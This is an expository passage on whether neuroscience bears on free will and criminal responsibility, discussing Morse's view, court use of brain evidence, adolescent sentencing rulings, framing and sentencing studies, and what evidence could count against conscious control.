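Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks much of this debate is irrelevant in court. Criminal responsibility depends on whether the defendant acted, with what intention or knowledge, and whether they were able to understand and respond to reasons. It doesn't depend on whether the act had causes or whether the defendant had free will in a philosopher's sense. Small children and some people with severe mental illness have an excuse because they lack the ability to understand and respond to reasons. Someone who acts under a threat of death may have an excuse because nobody could fairly expect them to refuse. Morse calls it the "fundamental psycholegal error" to think that finding a cause for an act, in the brain or elsewhere, excuses it. Since every act has causes, this would mean that nobody is ever responsible.

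The law does treat bypassing as relevant to responsibility. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home and killed his mother-in-law. Medical experts testified that he was sleepwalking. The jury acquitted him, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1992. He was acquitted because his reasoning had played no part, and whether a scientist could have predicted the drive was irrelevant.

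A sceptic can say that Morse describes the law's rules without showing that they are just. Greene and Cohen agree that neuroscience doesn't change those rules, but they deny that meeting them makes a person deserve to suffer. Morse's point still shows which neuroscience is relevant. A scan showing that a man couldn't follow an argument or control an impulse would matter, but a scan-based forecast of what he would do would not by itself excuse him.

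### Neural evidence in court

Defendants already use neurobiological evidence in court. The legal scholar Nita Farahany counted more than 250 American judicial opinions from 2012 that discussed a defendant's use of it, over twice as many as in 2007. Defendants offered it in about 5% of murder trials and a quarter of death-penalty trials, mostly to argue for reduced responsibility or a lighter sentence.

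Brain science has had more influence on rules for whole groups. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the US Supreme Court barred life imprisonment without parole for non-homicide crimes committed before age 18, citing evidence that the parts of the brain involved in controlling behaviour are still maturing in late adolescence. In 2024 the highest court in Massachusetts relied on similar evidence when it barred such sentences for crimes committed before age 21. This use of group averages is easier to defend than a forecast about one defendant, because a rule about age applies to the whole group.

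Judges have been warier of scans offered as evidence of what a particular person thinks. In 2010 a federal court in Tennessee refused to admit an fMRI lie-detection test from Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for health-care fraud, and an appeals court agreed in 2012.

Brain evidence can shorten or lengthen a sentence, since a damaged brain may make a defendant seem less to blame but more dangerous. In a 2012 study, Lisa Aspinwall and colleagues asked 181 American judges to sentence an imaginary violent offender diagnosed with psychopathy. Judges who also read an expert's account of its biological causes gave an average of 12.8 years, compared with 13.9 years for the others. Morse might call this a mild case of the error he describes, unless the judges thought the biology showed that the man was less able to control himself.

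The way lawyers describe the brain seems to matter less. Maoz, Sita and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?*, gave 609 people a case in which a driver hit a man. Some read that the driver's brain made him feel aggressive and that he struggled with his brain. Others read that he felt aggressive and struggled with himself. The first wording slightly lowered ratings of the driver's guilt, from 4.56 to 4.28 out of 7, but did not affect recommended prison terms. The effect on guilt disappeared in a version with a different crime and 1,794 people, and again in an exact repeat with 1,810.

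### What would count against conscious control

According to Schurger, Roskies and Maoz, evidence against free will would have to show clearly that people settle on a decision while unaware of it. They think predictions that are less than nearly perfect are open to doubt, since they may reflect only a leaning toward one choice. The choices should also matter to the people making them, unlike button presses. Researchers would have to check that their analysis doesn't carry later information back into earlier data, as some digital filters do.

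They want a high standard partly because a mistake would do harm, and they report that distressed readers write to them about free will. The risk of harm is a good reason for scientists to be careful about what they tell the public, but it isn't evidence that people have free will. The three say they are not arguing for or against it.

Even nearly perfect prediction would not show that conscious thinking is unnecessary for choice. Suppose researchers could use a brain scan to predict which of two job offers people would accept, ten seconds before those people were aware of choosing. Their conscious thinking in those ten seconds might still be a necessary step towards the choice. To find out, researchers would have to change what people were thinking about after making the prediction, for example by telling some of them five seconds later that the better-paid job was in a city they disliked.

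Suppose a scanner forecasts people's choices a few seconds ahead, and they then learn something they would normally care about. If they still chose as forecast, their conscious thinking in those last seconds would seem to have no effect on the choice. If they switched, it would have some effect. Schultze-Kraft's volunteers passed a simple version of this test when they cancelled movements that a computer had already detected, although a stop signal is a much cruder thing to respond to than a reason. A better scanner might predict the switch too, if its data included the coming news, but the switch would still show that what people learned had affected their choice.
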